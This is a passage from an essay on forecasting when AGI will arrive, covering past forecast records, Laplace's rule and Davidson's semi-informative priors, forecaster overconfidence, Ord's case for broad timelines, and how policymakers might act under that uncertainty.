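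In March 2025, Dario Amodei said AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months and nearly all of it within a year. That October he said the 90% forecast had come true inside Anthropic and at some companies it works with. Critics reply that he had been talking about code in general, and on that reading his forecast was too early. Even a correct figure would be hard to interpret, because AI can write most of the lines while people still decide what to build and check whether it works.

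*AI 2027* was early by much less. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo estimated that progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They raised the estimate to about 75% in July. At those rates, progress they expected in 12 months would take 16 to 18. They were grading their own forecast, but they concluded that it had been too fast.

### Are scores forecast too late and effects too early?

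Dwarkesh Patel, quoted by Epoch AI, thinks models become impressive at the rate predicted by people who expect AGI soon, but become useful at the slower rate predicted by people who expect it later. If that holds generally, forecasts of benchmark scores should tend to be too late and forecasts of real-world effects too early.

Recent forecasts of AI progress on tests or language tasks have mostly been too late. Metaculus users, superforecasters, experts and AI researchers all underestimated this progress, often badly. The clearest exceptions are the volunteers who made forecasts for 2025, and they already expected rapid progress.

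Forecasts of AI's effects are much less consistent. Driverless cars and the replacement of radiologists came later than predicted, and the public worried less about technology than the volunteers expected. But financial forecasts have been too low. Forecasters underestimated the AI companies' revenue, and Aschenbrenner's projection for infrastructure spending, which seemed extravagant in 2024, now looks too low. Participants in the 2022 tournament expected the most expensive training run of 2030 to cost only $100 million to $180 million. In 2023, Planned Obsolescence predicted that one would probably cost over $1 billion by 2025.

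One possible explanation is that spending on AI requires far fewer people to agree than replacing workers does. A company can subscribe to a model in an afternoon, but a hospital that wants to replace radiologists with AI needs approval from regulators, someone to take legal responsibility, and doctors who trust the results. Too few forecasts about jobs have reached their deadlines to test this explanation properly.

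The contrast also depends on how people collected the forecasts. The scores mostly come from surveys and tournaments, which record the median of a group. The best-known mistakes about cars and radiologists come from confident individuals, and critics remember them because they failed. Separating the effect of a forecast's subject from the effect of who made it would require the same people's answers to both types of question. The Metaculus tournament only weakly supports Patel's rule, and the 2025 survey includes one effect that forecasters underestimated and one that they overestimated. Murphy and colleagues have also asked their panel about effects, and the median expert expects AI to help with 18% of American working hours by 2030 and to use 7% of the country's electricity.

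### Does accuracy over a year or two carry over to AGI?

If accuracy on short-range questions carried over to long-range ones, readers could find the people with the best short-range records and adopt their dates for AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute ran a related test on its 2022 tournament, comparing forecasters' accuracy on the 38 settled questions with their beliefs about long-term dangers to humanity. The correlations were all close to zero, so the more accurate forecasters weren't consistently more or less worried than the others.

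The 2025 survey bears more directly on when AGI will arrive. Respondents who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 and those who expected it later forecast that year's developments about equally well. Epoch AI explains how two people can agree about next year's benchmark scores and still disagree by decades about AGI. Ege Erdil, who expects AGI much later than Lifland does, puts less weight on benchmarks as a measure of progress towards it, so a year of benchmark results can't settle their disagreement.

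A good short-range record may also require little more than following a trend. Individual participants in the 2022 tournament failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that continued the current trend. The median of everyone's answers was much more accurate, but it didn't beat the trend rule either. Someone can do well on next year's questions by extending the trend, without knowing whether it leads to AGI or when it will stop.

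In Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser looked for direct evidence about forecasts of ten years or more, but found it hard to learn much from old ones. Most were vague, gave no probabilities, and had no simple baseline for comparison. In 1964, for example, forecasters expected "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, and it is unclear whether a program that did well only on IQ tests would count. He commissioned a study of old forecasts, but its scoring method could give perverse results. A 1975 forecast about NASA's antennas in 1985 was marked 13 years wrong because what it described was already true in 1972.

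Philip Tetlock's study of political and economic forecasts was better designed. Tetlock has said that experts' accuracy declined toward chance five years out, but the scores that Muehlhauser reproduces show a fairly small decline. Experts' probabilities differed from the real frequencies by about 15 percentage points on forecasts for one or two years ahead, and by about 16 points on longer forecasts, mostly for three to five years. They predicted about 16% of the variation in outcomes on the shorter forecasts and 13% on the longer ones. The experts' skill was therefore modest and declined slowly, though very few of the forecasts looked ten years ahead.

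Tetlock's experts also had an advantage over AGI forecasters, because elections, recessions and changes of government happen often enough for people to learn how common they are. Sarma and colleagues add that AI researchers know the subject but not necessarily how to forecast, while superforecasters have the opposite problem. Nobody has evidence for how much weight to give each group's AGI forecasts. In the 2022 tournament, the two groups were about equally accurate across all the settled questions, but the experts did better on the AI questions.

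Superforecasters' long-range answers also depend heavily on the wording of the question. In the tournament, they gave a 21% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would say AGI existed by 2050. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that they soon afterwards gave a 13% chance of AGI by 2070, defined as cheap AI that could fully replace human labour. The second question used a stricter definition but allowed 20 more years. The answers to two further questions are harder to reconcile. About 26% of superforecasters gave that kind of AGI at least a 50% chance by 2070, but about 38% agreed that AGI would arise within 50 years, or by 2072.

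The tournament's next questions resolve in 2030, and one is whether Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance, and the five AI experts who answered gave it 9%. If he has, the result will favour the experts' forecast by nine to one, but if he hasn't, it will barely distinguish the two forecasts, because both groups thought that outcome at least 91% likely.

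## How much should past failures lower the probability of AGI soon?

Until AGI exists, every expired forecast of its arrival has to be a failure. At the end of 2029, the record will contain the same failures whether researchers build AGI in 2030 or not until 2200. An unbroken run of failed forecasts therefore can't help anyone choose between those dates, however long the run is, because each failure shows only that AGI hasn't arrived.

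The probability people placed on those dates is more informative. Suppose a reader in 1960 trusts two forecasting methods equally. The first gives a 90% chance of human-level machines by 1980, which is roughly what Simon's confidence suggests, and the second gives 20%. If 1980 passes without such machines, the first method gave that outcome a 10% chance and the second gave it 80%. The evidence favours the second method by eight to one, so the reader's trust in the first should fall from 50% to 11%. It should fall by the same amount even if a hundred people had repeated Simon's forecast for Simon's reasons.

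Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2028 and a 50% chance by the end of 2036. If 2028 ends without AGI, she moves that 10% to later dates, in proportion to the probability she had already given them. Her chance of AGI by the end of 2036 drops only from 50% to about 44%, because 40 of the remaining 90 percentage points were on dates before 2037.

Most early forecasters gave no probabilities, so nobody can do this calculation exactly for them. I. J. Good thought in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine was more likely than not by 2000, so he put more than half of his probability on dates that have passed. Minsky, who was "convinced" in 1967, presumably put more.

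### Seventy years without success

The time researchers have spent trying to build AGI can also provide a base rate, a starting probability estimated before considering how AI works. The usual tool is the rule of succession, which the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace used to estimate how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow if all you know is that it has risen every day so far. He assumed that each day has the same unknown chance of a sunrise, and that every chance from 0 to 100% was equally plausible at the start. After *s* successes in *n* trials, the chance of success in the next trial is then (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2). For example, after three sunrises in three days, the chance of a sunrise on the fourth day is 4/5.

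For AGI, each year since the Dartmouth project of 1956 can count as a trial. Seventy have failed, so the chance of success next year is 1/72. To get the chance for the next ten years, multiply the chances of failure, which rise slightly each year:

71/72 × 72/73 × … × 80/81 = 71/81

The chance of AGI within ten years is the remaining 10/81, or about 12%. In 1976, after twenty years of failure, the same calculation would have given 10/31, or about 32%. By this rule, the fifty years of failure since then have lowered the ten-year probability by 20 percentage points.

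It hardly matters whether the trials are months, years or decades. Counting 840 failed months gives 12.5% for the next ten years, and counting seven failed decades gives 11%. But the probability can be much higher if the trials are units of research effort. If the next decade brings as much research as all the decades so far, there are as many trials ahead as behind, and the rule gives about 50%. A field that grows steadily by 7% a year would meet this condition, because its total effort doubles about every ten years. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), Tom Davidson, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, tried several versions of the rule and found a similar jump. The chance of AGI by 2036 was 20% when the trials were calendar years and 71% when they were years of work by one researcher.

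A commenter on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, used the growth of the field to argue for early dates. If the number of people interested in AI timing keeps doubling until AGI arrives, about half of them will live through the last doubling. Someone wondering about AGI should therefore expect it to arrive soon. But the field was also growing in the 1960s, so Minsky could have used the same argument to support his forecast.

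### Why Laplace's rule starts too high

If each year of research counts as one trial, Laplace's rule gives a 50% chance of AGI in the first year and a 91% chance within the first ten. Even Simon allowed twenty years. Davidson objects that anyone in 1956 would have known that ambitious research projects rarely succeed in their first year. Because the rule's initial estimate is far too high, its estimate is still too high after decades of failure.

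The problem gets worse if AGI might be impossible. Suppose someone in 1956 gave that a 20% chance and used Laplace's rule for the other 80%. The rule gives seventy straight years of failure a probability of 1/71, while impossibility makes them certain. By now this person would be about 95% sure that AGI was impossible, and would put the chance of AGI in the next ten years at under 1%, compared with 12% under Laplace's rule alone. Seventy years of failure on a hard problem doesn't justify that much confidence that it is impossible.

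Davidson keeps the structure of the rule but lets the forecaster choose where to start. If the chance of success in the first trial is 1/*N*, then after *n* failures the chance in the next trial is 1/(*N* + *n*). Laplace's rule is the case where *N* is 2. A further setting controls how quickly failures lower the estimate, but it makes little difference within the range he finds reasonable. Applying the formula to the seventy years since 1956 gives:

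| Chance in the first year | Chance in the first ten years | Yearly chance after 70 failures | Chance in the next ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 91% | 1/72 | 12% |
| 1/50 | 17% | 1/120 | 7.8% |
| 1/100 | 9.2% | 1/170 | 5.6% |
| 1/300 | 3.2% | 1/370 | 2.6% |
| 1/1,000 | 1.0% | 1/1,070 | 0.9% |

Past failures should greatly lower the estimate of someone who expected quick success, but they should hardly affect someone who always thought AGI would take centuries, because that person expected seventy years without it. So a very low probability today has to come mainly from a belief that AGI was extremely hard to begin with. Seventy years of failed attempts are not enough on their own to conclude that AGI won't arrive in the next ten.

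### Choosing where to start

The first-year chance therefore matters more than the failures do, and nobody can measure it. Davidson estimates it from four reference classes, or groups of past cases that resemble AGI in some way:

| Reference class | Evidence | Chance in the first year | How informative he finds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious research field is trying to build | 11 successes, with a median of 75 years | At least 1/3,000; estimates of 1/300 and 1/50 | Most |
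| Important technologies that researchers were working on in 2020 | Ten in progress, few likely to succeed within a decade | Below 1/100 | Weakly |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | Perhaps two in history | Below 1/130 | Somewhat |
| Famous mathematical conjectures | Yearly rate at which mathematicians settle them | About 1/170 | Least |

The conjectures have the best data, but proving a theorem is not much like building AGI. The most relevant class has weaker data, because a list of successes leaves out fields that failed or have not yet succeeded. Davidson tries to allow for this and settles on a range of 1/1,000 to 1/100, with a central estimate of 1/300. He calls all four arguments fairly weak and thinks a reasonable person could differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more.

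The starting date is also open to dispute. Starting in 5000 BC, on the grounds that people were already trying to automate their work, would add thousands of failures and make AGI soon look very unlikely if every year counted equally. A year of Bronze Age toolmaking was far less than a full attempt at AGI, however. When Davidson weights earlier years by population, economic growth or technological progress, everything before 1956 counts as only 139 to 220 modern years. If the count instead starts in 2000, when computing power comparable to the brain's first became affordable, there are only 26 failures, and Laplace's rule gives a 27% chance of AGI in the next ten years.

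To allow for the growth of research, Davidson counts each 1% increase in total researcher-years as a trial, rather than each researcher-year. Going from 100 researcher-years to 101 then counts the same as going from 100,000 to 101,000, which fits evidence from other fields that progress gets harder as a field matures. The number of AI papers had been growing by about 11% a year, compared with about 4% for American research effort in general, so AI gets more than twice as many trials a year as a typical field. This raises his central estimate of the probability of AGI by 2036 from 4% to 8%. Using growth in computing power to count trials instead raises it to 15%.

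To combine these versions into an overall figure, he starts by giving 30% of the weight to each of the three kinds of trial and 10% to AGI being impossible. He then shifts weight away from the versions under which failure up to 2020 was least likely. This gives about an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, and plausible choices give between 1% and 18%. For 2100 he gives 20%, with a range from 5% to 35%. AGI here means programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

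Those figures date from the start of 2021. If AGI hasn't arrived by 2025, Davidson's central estimate for 2036 falls to 4.6%, partly because fewer years remain. But his central case assumes that the largest training run will cost $1 billion in 2036, which now looks too low, since Planned Obsolescence described that level as likely by 2025. Faster growth in computing means more trials before 2036, so an updated estimate might be higher than 4.6%.

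### What the reviewers objected to

The economist Robin Hanson was one of three academics who reviewed Davidson's report. In *Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2020), he contrasted ideal mathematical papers, which make their assumptions clear at the start, with papers whose readers have to search for them. The version of the report published three months later has a table of its main inputs near the beginning. Readers can therefore see Davidson's choices, but they still have to decide whether they agree, and Davidson says he set the weights by intuition.

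Another reviewer objected to expressing so much uncertainty as a single probability. A gambler might give a 50% chance of heads both to a coin tested thousands of times and to one of unknown bias, but a few more tosses would change the second estimate much more. This reviewer also doubted that the model covered everything important. For example, a government might turn against AI research, or a country might attack a rival that seemed close to a breakthrough. The 1% to 18% range doesn't account for such surprises, because it comes from varying only the inputs already in the model.

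The same reviewer thought the model dealt poorly with research that requires several stages. If AGI needs three breakthroughs, the chance of success next year is nearly zero before the first and much higher after the second. Davidson tested multi-stage models and found that they gave very low probabilities for the early decades, but later came within a factor of two of his main model. By then, all but one of the steps might be complete. The main model is therefore adequate for someone who knows nothing about the remaining steps, but a forecaster with evidence about them should use that evidence.

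A commenter on *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, an illustrated guide to the report, rejected the idea of a "first trial" as useless. The idea is artificial, since nobody made one clear attempt at AGI in 1956 and another in 1957. But the first-year chance can be understood more naturally as a guess, made as if work had not yet started, about how long AGI would take. A chance of 1/300, for example, amounts to even odds of success within 299 years. Making that guess is the harder problem, because nobody in 1956 had a good way to do it and anyone who tries now knows what happened next.

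A good test would be to apply the method to other technologies that people in 1920 expected to be important, and see whether its probabilities matched what happened. Davidson lists this as future work. Without such a test, his figures follow from reasonable assumptions, but we don't know how accurate the method is.

### Combining a base rate with a model

Base rates leave out nearly everything people have learned about AI. When Davidson estimated one in 2021, he deliberately excluded test results, expert surveys and estimates of how much computing power AGI needs. Coefficient Giving's *Report on Semi-Informative Priors* describes the base rate as a starting point, which forecasters raise or lower in response to such evidence.

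In 2021, Davidson thought forecasters should lower their probabilities of AGI in the next few years because AI was nowhere near human performance at many tasks, including scientific research. That reason is weaker now that AI has solved open problems in mathematics, though AI agents still did badly on the two NeurIPS projects.

The simplest way to combine a base rate with a more detailed model is to take a weighted average. Suppose a model based on trends in computing power gives AGI a 50% chance within ten years, and Laplace's rule gives 12%. With half the weight on each, the result is 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 12% = 31%. Other choices give:

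| Weight on the model | With a base rate of 12% | With a base rate of 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 22% | 16% |
| 50% | 31% | 28% |
| 75% | 41% | 39% |

The weight on the model matters much more here than the base rate. Replacing Laplace's 12% with 5%, close to Davidson's later figure, lowers the combined result by two to five points, while moving the weight from 25% to 75% raises it by about 20. Arguing over whether the true base rate is 5% or 12% is therefore mostly a distraction for someone who hasn't decided how far to trust the model.

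The historical record can help set that weight. In the example of the 1960 reader, trust in a method like Simon's fell from 50% to 11% once its dates had passed. If today's model used the same method, it should get 11% of the weight, and the combined probability would be about 16%. But a model based on measured trends in time horizons couldn't have placed any probability on 1980, because nobody had the measurements. The old failures count against the newer model only if it shares whatever made the old method fail, such as assuming that success on small problems would carry over to large ones.

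Suppose a forecaster thinks there is an even chance that the new model has the old flaw. Its weight should then be halfway between 11% and 50%, or about 31%, and her combined probability of AGI within ten years is about 24%. If she saw no resemblance at all, that probability would stay at 31%. In this example, the failures of Simon's generation lower the probability by 0 to 15 points, depending on how closely the new method resembles the old. The starting weights are invented, but to do the calculation, a critic and a defender must each state how much resemblance they see.

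The model's own record should also affect how much weight we give it. But a good record over a year or two is weak evidence about whether the trend leads to AGI, and an error on that point would make the 50% estimate most inaccurate.

Averaging a forecast with a base rate can also count the same failures twice. AI researchers who answer a survey know that earlier forecasts failed, and some will already have chosen later dates for that reason. The same problem arises with a forecaster like Scott Alexander, who has already widened his range in case he is fundamentally mistaken. Averaging makes most sense for a model that does not account for past failures, such as a plain extrapolation of computing power.

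A base rate can pull a forecast towards earlier dates as well as later ones. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) estimates the chance of AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less. It multiplies the probabilities of a series of necessary steps and gets a result below 1%. Davidson's yearly formula, with a first-year chance of 1/300, would have given AGI about a 5% chance over the same twenty years. Weighting the two equally would give a forecast near 3%, at least three times the paper's figure.

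Small errors in probabilities compound when many of them are multiplied together. Ten steps with a 60% chance each give an overall probability of 0.6%, while ten steps with an 80% chance each give 11%. A forecaster who is slightly too pessimistic about every step can therefore be far too pessimistic about the final outcome, even if each probability correctly assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded. If Simon's error is a reason to distrust detailed models, it is also a reason to distrust this one.

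### Fusion, flight, nuclear energy and Go

People who argue about AGI often compare it with a famous technology instead of doing the calculation. Sceptics tend to cite fusion power. In 1955 the physicist Homi Bhabha told a United Nations conference in Geneva that someone would find a way to control fusion energy within two decades. More than seventy years later, nobody has built a commercial fusion power station.

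People who expect AGI soon can choose examples of forecasts that were too pessimistic. In October 1903 a *New York Times* editorial suggested that a working flying machine might take one to ten million years, and the Wright brothers flew that December. Wilbur Wright later recalled telling his brother in 1901 that people wouldn't fly for fifty years. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his time, dismissed getting useful power from atoms as moonshine. Enrico Fermi's team achieved a controlled chain reaction nine years later. In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who had written one of the strongest programs for the board game Go, guessed that a computer might need another ten years to beat the best players. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016.

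Wright, Rutherford and Coulom knew their subjects as well as anyone alive, so these examples show that leading experts can be too pessimistic about an advance only a few years away, but not how often that happens. In the essay for Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser observes that most arguments about long-range forecasting rely on anecdotes, with supporters listing old forecasts that look prescient and skeptics listing famous failures. Three pessimistic errors and one optimistic one can't establish that experts are usually too pessimistic, because a critic could just as easily have listed overly optimistic forecasts, such as Simon's and those about fusion, driverless cars and cheap hydrogen.

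The lists are also distorted because nobody can prove that a forecast was too pessimistic until the technology exists, so all the clear examples come from technologies that worked. An optimistic forecast can fail whether or not the technology eventually works. The day before the Wright brothers flew, every expired forecast of powered flight had failed, as every expired forecast of commercial fusion has today. Comparing the two records wouldn't have shown that flight was a day away and that fusion would take generations.

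The comparisons are more useful when they identify what slowed or helped progress. Physicists knew that fusion was possible because it powers the sun, but containing the fuel was far harder than they expected. AGI would resemble fusion if the remaining obstacles, such as learning on the job or managing a long project, remained despite every increase in effort. Go had clear rules and a definite winner, so a program could play itself millions of times and learn from the results. AGI would resemble Go only as far as companies can find similarly reliable feedback for other work.

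A fairer count would start from old predictions, without choosing the technologies first. Davidson suggests collecting predictions, made between about 1850 and 1920, of technologies that seemed wildly ambitious at the time, and working out what share of them came true. The collection would have to include forgotten predictions as well as famous ones, because people are much more likely to remember a wild prediction if it came true.

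## How wide should the uncertainty be, and how should people act on it?

People who give a range for an unknown number usually make it too narrow, an error psychologists call overprecision. To measure it, psychologists ask people for a low and a high value that should have the answer between them 90% of the time, then count how often they do. Soll, Palley and colleagues report in *Overconfidence in probability distributions* that such ranges contain the truth as little as 50% of the time. In the experiments in *Fermian guesstimation can boost the wisdom-of-the-inner-crowd*, the ranges contained it only about 30% to 35% of the time.

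The confidence level people are asked for can have surprisingly little effect on how wide a range they give. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* describes a study by Teigen and Jørgensen in which software developers estimated how long various tasks would take. Some were asked for ranges they were 90% sure of, others 75% or 50%, and all three groups gave equally wide ranges. An AGI forecaster's "80% interval" may likewise be just a range that felt reasonable.

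According to *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler*, people are well calibrated when they judge how likely a given interval is to contain the truth, although the intervals they produce themselves are far too narrow. So it may be better to ask forecasters for the chance of AGI by 2030, 2040 and 2060 than for an earliest and a latest date. But changing the question this way can also move the median by many years, as it did in Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey.

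### What training and feedback improve

Professional experience doesn't eliminate overprecision. The Irish Times' *professional forecasters cant forecast* (2024) reports on a study of 16,559 economic forecasts made since 1968. The economists were 53% confident on average but right only 23% of the time, and even when they were completely certain, they were right only two thirds of the time. These forecasters regularly learned whether their forecasts had been right. *Overprecision increases subsequent surprise* says that frequent feedback should teach people to be less sure, but that because the error persists, feedback doesn't seem to fully correct it.

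The same long-running survey of economists shows that overconfidence grows the further ahead they forecast. Liberty Street Economics' *Are Professional Forecasters Overconfident?* (2024) compares their errors on growth and inflation from 1982 to 2022 with the uncertainty they had stated. For forecasts one to two years ahead, the squared errors were two to four times as large as the stated uncertainty implied, so the ranges needed to be about 1.4 to 2 times as wide. For forecasts less than a year ahead, the ranges were, if anything, slightly too wide. The estimates for the longer forecasts are imprecise, and for inflation the gap could be due to chance.

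Calibration can be much better than this. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) analysed almost 500,000 forecasts that 2,860 volunteers made about world events over three years. On average the volunteers were 65.4% sure of their answers and right 63.3% of the time. They were more overconfident when they claimed complete certainty, as those forecasts came true only 84% of the time.

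The researchers randomly assigned volunteers to work alone or in online teams of about 15, with or without an hour of training:

| | Average confidence | Correct | Overconfidence, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 64.9% | 60.7% | 4.3 |
| Alone, trained | 63.5% | 61.5% | 2.0 |
| Team, untrained | 65.8% | 62.9% | 2.8 |
| Team, trained | 64.3% | 63.6% | 0.7 |

The training taught people to ask how often similar events had happened, to average several opinions, to use statistical models where they could, and to watch for common biases. It roughly halved overconfidence among people working alone, and the benefit lasted through the year. Further years of practice didn't improve calibration. People who considered themselves more expert on a question didn't do noticeably better on it, which is a reason not to trust AGI forecasters more just because they sound sure of their expertise.

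These volunteers got much more feedback than AGI forecasters do. Their questions stayed open for 114 days on average, and the average volunteer answered 65 of them. Someone who forecasts AGI for 2038 gets no result for years. The competition shows that people can learn to give realistic probabilities, but only for questions that resolve quickly.

### Widening a range and moving it later

A waiting time can't be less than zero but can be very long. Forecasters therefore often describe it with a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve. AGI is then as likely to take less than half the median time as more than double it. If the median is *m* years and the 80% interval runs from *m*/*k* to *m* × *k* years, the chance of AGI within *t* years is

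Φ(1.28 × ln(*t*/*m*) / ln *k*)

where Φ is the share of a bell curve that lies below a given number of standard deviations. For a median of 12 years and an 80% interval of 6 to 24, *k* is 2. For three years the bracket comes to about −2.56, and the chance is about 0.5%. Changing the width and the median gives:

| Median | 80% interval | Chance within 3 years | Chance of more than 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
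| 12 years | 6 to 24 years | 0.5% | 5% |
| 12 years | 3 to 48 years | 10% | 20% |
| 24 years | 12 to 48 years | Under 0.01% | 34% |
| 24 years | 6 to 96 years | 3% | 42% |

The pioneers' dates were too early and their ranges too narrow. Suppose a forecaster starts with a narrow forecast and corrects it for both errors. Widening the range around the same median would alone make AGI within three years about twenty times as likely, while doubling every date would alone make it almost impossible. Doing both raises her probability to 3%, about five times her original figure, so correcting for both errors can leave a forecaster more worried about the next three years than before.

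The economists' errors suggest how much a narrow forecast might need to be widened. Making the first range 1.4 times as wide on the logarithmic scale gives about 4.5 to 32 years and raises the chance of AGI within three years to 3.5%. Making it twice as wide gives the second row of the table. AGI forecasts extend much further than two years ahead, so the right correction could be larger. But it depends on how narrow the original forecast was. If a range already runs from 3 to 100 years around a median of 12, doubling its width on the same scale would make it run from nine months to more than 800 years.

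### Ord's case for broad timelines

Toby Ord's forecast for transformative AI has that 3-to-100-year range. His median is 2038, 12 years away, so his forecast resembles the table's second row but with a longer tail of late dates. He gives about a one in five chance of such AI within five years, close to the 21% in the second row.

Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast for AI at the level of top experts is nearly as broad in proportion, with a range of 1 to more than 25 years and a median of 4. In the Forethought essay, Ord imagines explaining this forecast to a policymaker, who concludes that Kokotajlo has no idea when such AI will arrive and that it could be next year or six presidential terms away. Ord thinks this is a fairly good summary of both Kokotajlo's forecast and his own.

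Ord thinks everyone should have a broad range of dates, for two reasons. First, very capable, well-informed people disagree about the date, and someone with a narrow range has to assume that almost none of them sees more clearly than she does. Ord says that among equals, the other person sees more clearly half the time. Many of these people also come from different fields, and no one person can judge all their evidence. Second, the experts' own ranges are broad. In a summary of leading forecasts from 2023, every 80% interval was at least 50 years wide.

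An obvious objection is that the experts aren't equally reliable, so a reader should follow the best ones instead of spreading her probability over everybody's dates. Suppose one expert gives a median of 4 years and an 80% interval of 2 to 8, and another gives a median of 30 years and an interval of 15 to 60. A reader can combine their lognormal forecasts, giving each a weight equal to her probability that this expert is the one to follow:

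| Weight on the early expert | Weight on the late expert | Combined median | Combined 80% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 11 years | 2.5 to 47 years |
| 80% | 20% | 4.8 years | 2.1 to 30 years |
| 95% | 5% | 4.1 years | 2.0 to 9.6 years |

If a reader trusts the early expert four times as much as the late one, the median moves a long way, but the range stays very wide. It becomes narrow only if the reader is about 95% sure which expert to follow. Nobody has a track record of AGI forecasts that could justify such certainty, and in the 2025 forecasting survey, people who expected machine intelligence early did about as well as people who expected it late. Unequal reliability is therefore a good reason to weight experts differently, but a weak reason to reject a broad range.

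Ord's argument has other weaknesses. A reader has to decide whose disagreement counts, because including everyone with an opinion could widen her range almost without limit. Some disagreement is also about definitions. Combining Ege Erdil's date for the full automation of remote work with Kokotajlo's for AI at the level of top experts would give a range too wide for either event. Ord's best example avoids this problem because it compares forecasts of the same event. In 2023 Kokotajlo, Erdil and Ajeya Cotra all forecast when AI could replace people in 99% of fully remote jobs, and their medians were very different even though their ranges overlapped a lot.

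Informed people can also share a mistake, so a range that covers all their opinions may still be too narrow. In 2022, for example, experts and superforecasters both underestimated AI's progress in mathematics.

The advice would have worked well in the early 1960s. A reader who took Shannon and Licklider as seriously as Simon would have assigned substantial probability to AGI arriving after 2026. She still wouldn't have known when it would arrive, but she would have avoided planning her life around Simon's forecast of 1980.

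### A procedure for forecasters

A forecaster who wants to avoid the pioneers' errors could work like this:

1. Define the event. State what the system must be able to do, at what cost, whether people must already be using it widely, and who will decide that it has arrived.
2. Start from a base rate, before looking at any detailed model.
3. Add models of different kinds, such as one based on computing power and one based on the length of tasks. Write down what would have to be true for each trend to lead to AGI.
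4. Reserve some probability for all the models being wrong.
5. Publish the dates by which AGI has a 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 90% chance of arriving, and the chance that it never does.
6. Make predictions about the next year or two, score them, and revise the forecast.

The fourth step can change a forecast more than any other. Suppose the models together give a median of 6 years and an 80% interval of 3 to 12. A forecaster puts 70% of her weight on them and 30% on a simple base rate of 0.5% a year. Her median moves only from 6 years to 8, but the date by which AGI is 90% likely moves from 12 years away to more than 200. Her published percentiles now reflect that she has almost no idea when AGI will come if the models fail.

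Choosing the 30% and deciding which dates to assign it to both take judgement. Models can also predict dates that are too late, as Cotra's did when it underestimated algorithmic progress, so a careful forecaster would put some of the 30% on dates earlier than her models suggest. If she publishes the weight, readers who trust the models more or less than she does can substitute their own.

For the last step, forecasters often use the Brier score, which in its simplest form is the squared difference between the stated probability and the result (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). Lower scores are better. A 70% forecast scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland did something similar when they graded *AI 2027*.

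Interim predictions can reveal that a forecaster's ranges are too narrow, though they can't show whether a date for AGI is right. If a forecaster gives 80% intervals for twenty benchmark scores and revenue figures, about 16 should contain the result. If the intervals were well calibrated and the questions independent, ten or fewer would contain the result less than once in 300 attempts. AI results tend to rise and fall together, so the questions won't be fully independent, but ten out of twenty would still be a good reason to widen the next set of ranges.

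### Preparing for early and late arrival

People who rely on forecasts have to act before anyone knows when AGI will arrive. Ord warns policymakers against waiting for the uncertainty to clear up, because it probably won't until AGI is almost here, when only crude, hasty measures will be possible.

He recommends hedging, which here means putting somewhat more effort into planning for early arrival than its probability alone would justify, because people would be least prepared for it. He thinks governments, academics and civil society do too little of this. But people who already work on AI risk may have gone beyond hedging to betting on early arrival.

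Plans for early arrival can become useless if AGI takes longer. By 2035, the United States will have had at least one change of president, other companies may lead the field, and China may have built its own strong chip industry. Ord therefore advises people who may need influence later not to give up their principles to please whoever is in charge now. He also warns them against statements that would discredit them if AGI came late. For example, if someone tells the public that AGI will arrive in 2027 and it doesn't, people may no longer listen to them in 2032.

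Slow projects are also worthwhile because transformative AI may arrive late. Ord estimates that a book takes about five years from planning to real influence. If there is a one in five chance that transformative AI arrives first, the book keeps about 80% of its value. Under Kokotajlo's forecast, a five-year project would keep a bit less than half of its value, but it could still be the best choice if it would otherwise do three times as much good as the quick alternative. Ord guesses that someone whose best option takes five to ten years should stick with it in about half of cases after allowing for early AI.

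A person who expects AGI soon could reply that few people are preparing for early arrival, and that a safety test or an emergency plan written for 2028 might still be useful in 2040, whereas a research field that takes until 2040 to mature would be no help if AGI arrived in 2028. Ord accepts that work on AI safety and governance is more neglected now than it will be later, and that this sometimes matters more than the risk of finishing too late. The case for slow projects is therefore strongest for people with an unusual opportunity, such as the chance to found an organisation that could grow for decades.

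### The costs of being wrong

Being unprepared for AGI could be much worse than preparing too early. Sarma and colleagues write that if AGI arrived in the early 2030s without preparation, companies might release dangerous systems without safeguards, and governments might regulate in a panic. If AGI instead arrived in 2050, the early preparations would have produced technical experts and ways of testing AI, which are useful anyway.

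But some preparations do lasting damage if they come too early. Strict rules could protect large companies from start-ups, obstruct open-source developers, and prevent people from using AI for defence. These harms are easy to overlook because nobody can count the inventions a rule prevented. The argument that preparing too late is worse than preparing too early can also justify almost any spending if someone imagines a large enough disaster.

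A government can take many cheap precautions without settling when AGI will arrive, but whether expensive ones are worthwhile depends on how likely it is to arrive soon. Suppose a measure costs $1 billion and would prevent $20 billion of harm if AGI arrived within five years, but would otherwise be useless. It is worth paying for if the chance of AGI within five years is above 5%. Ord puts that chance at about 20% and Kokotajlo at more than 50%, so, leaving aside their different definitions, both would pay. If the measure cost $8 billion, the chance would have to be above 40%, and only Kokotajlo would pay.

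For this reason Sarma and colleagues favour investments that help whenever AGI arrives, such as government expertise and independent testing. They recommend different timing for different policies:

- Security measures should respond to what AI systems can demonstrably do, even before companies release them, and should assume the shorter plausible timelines.
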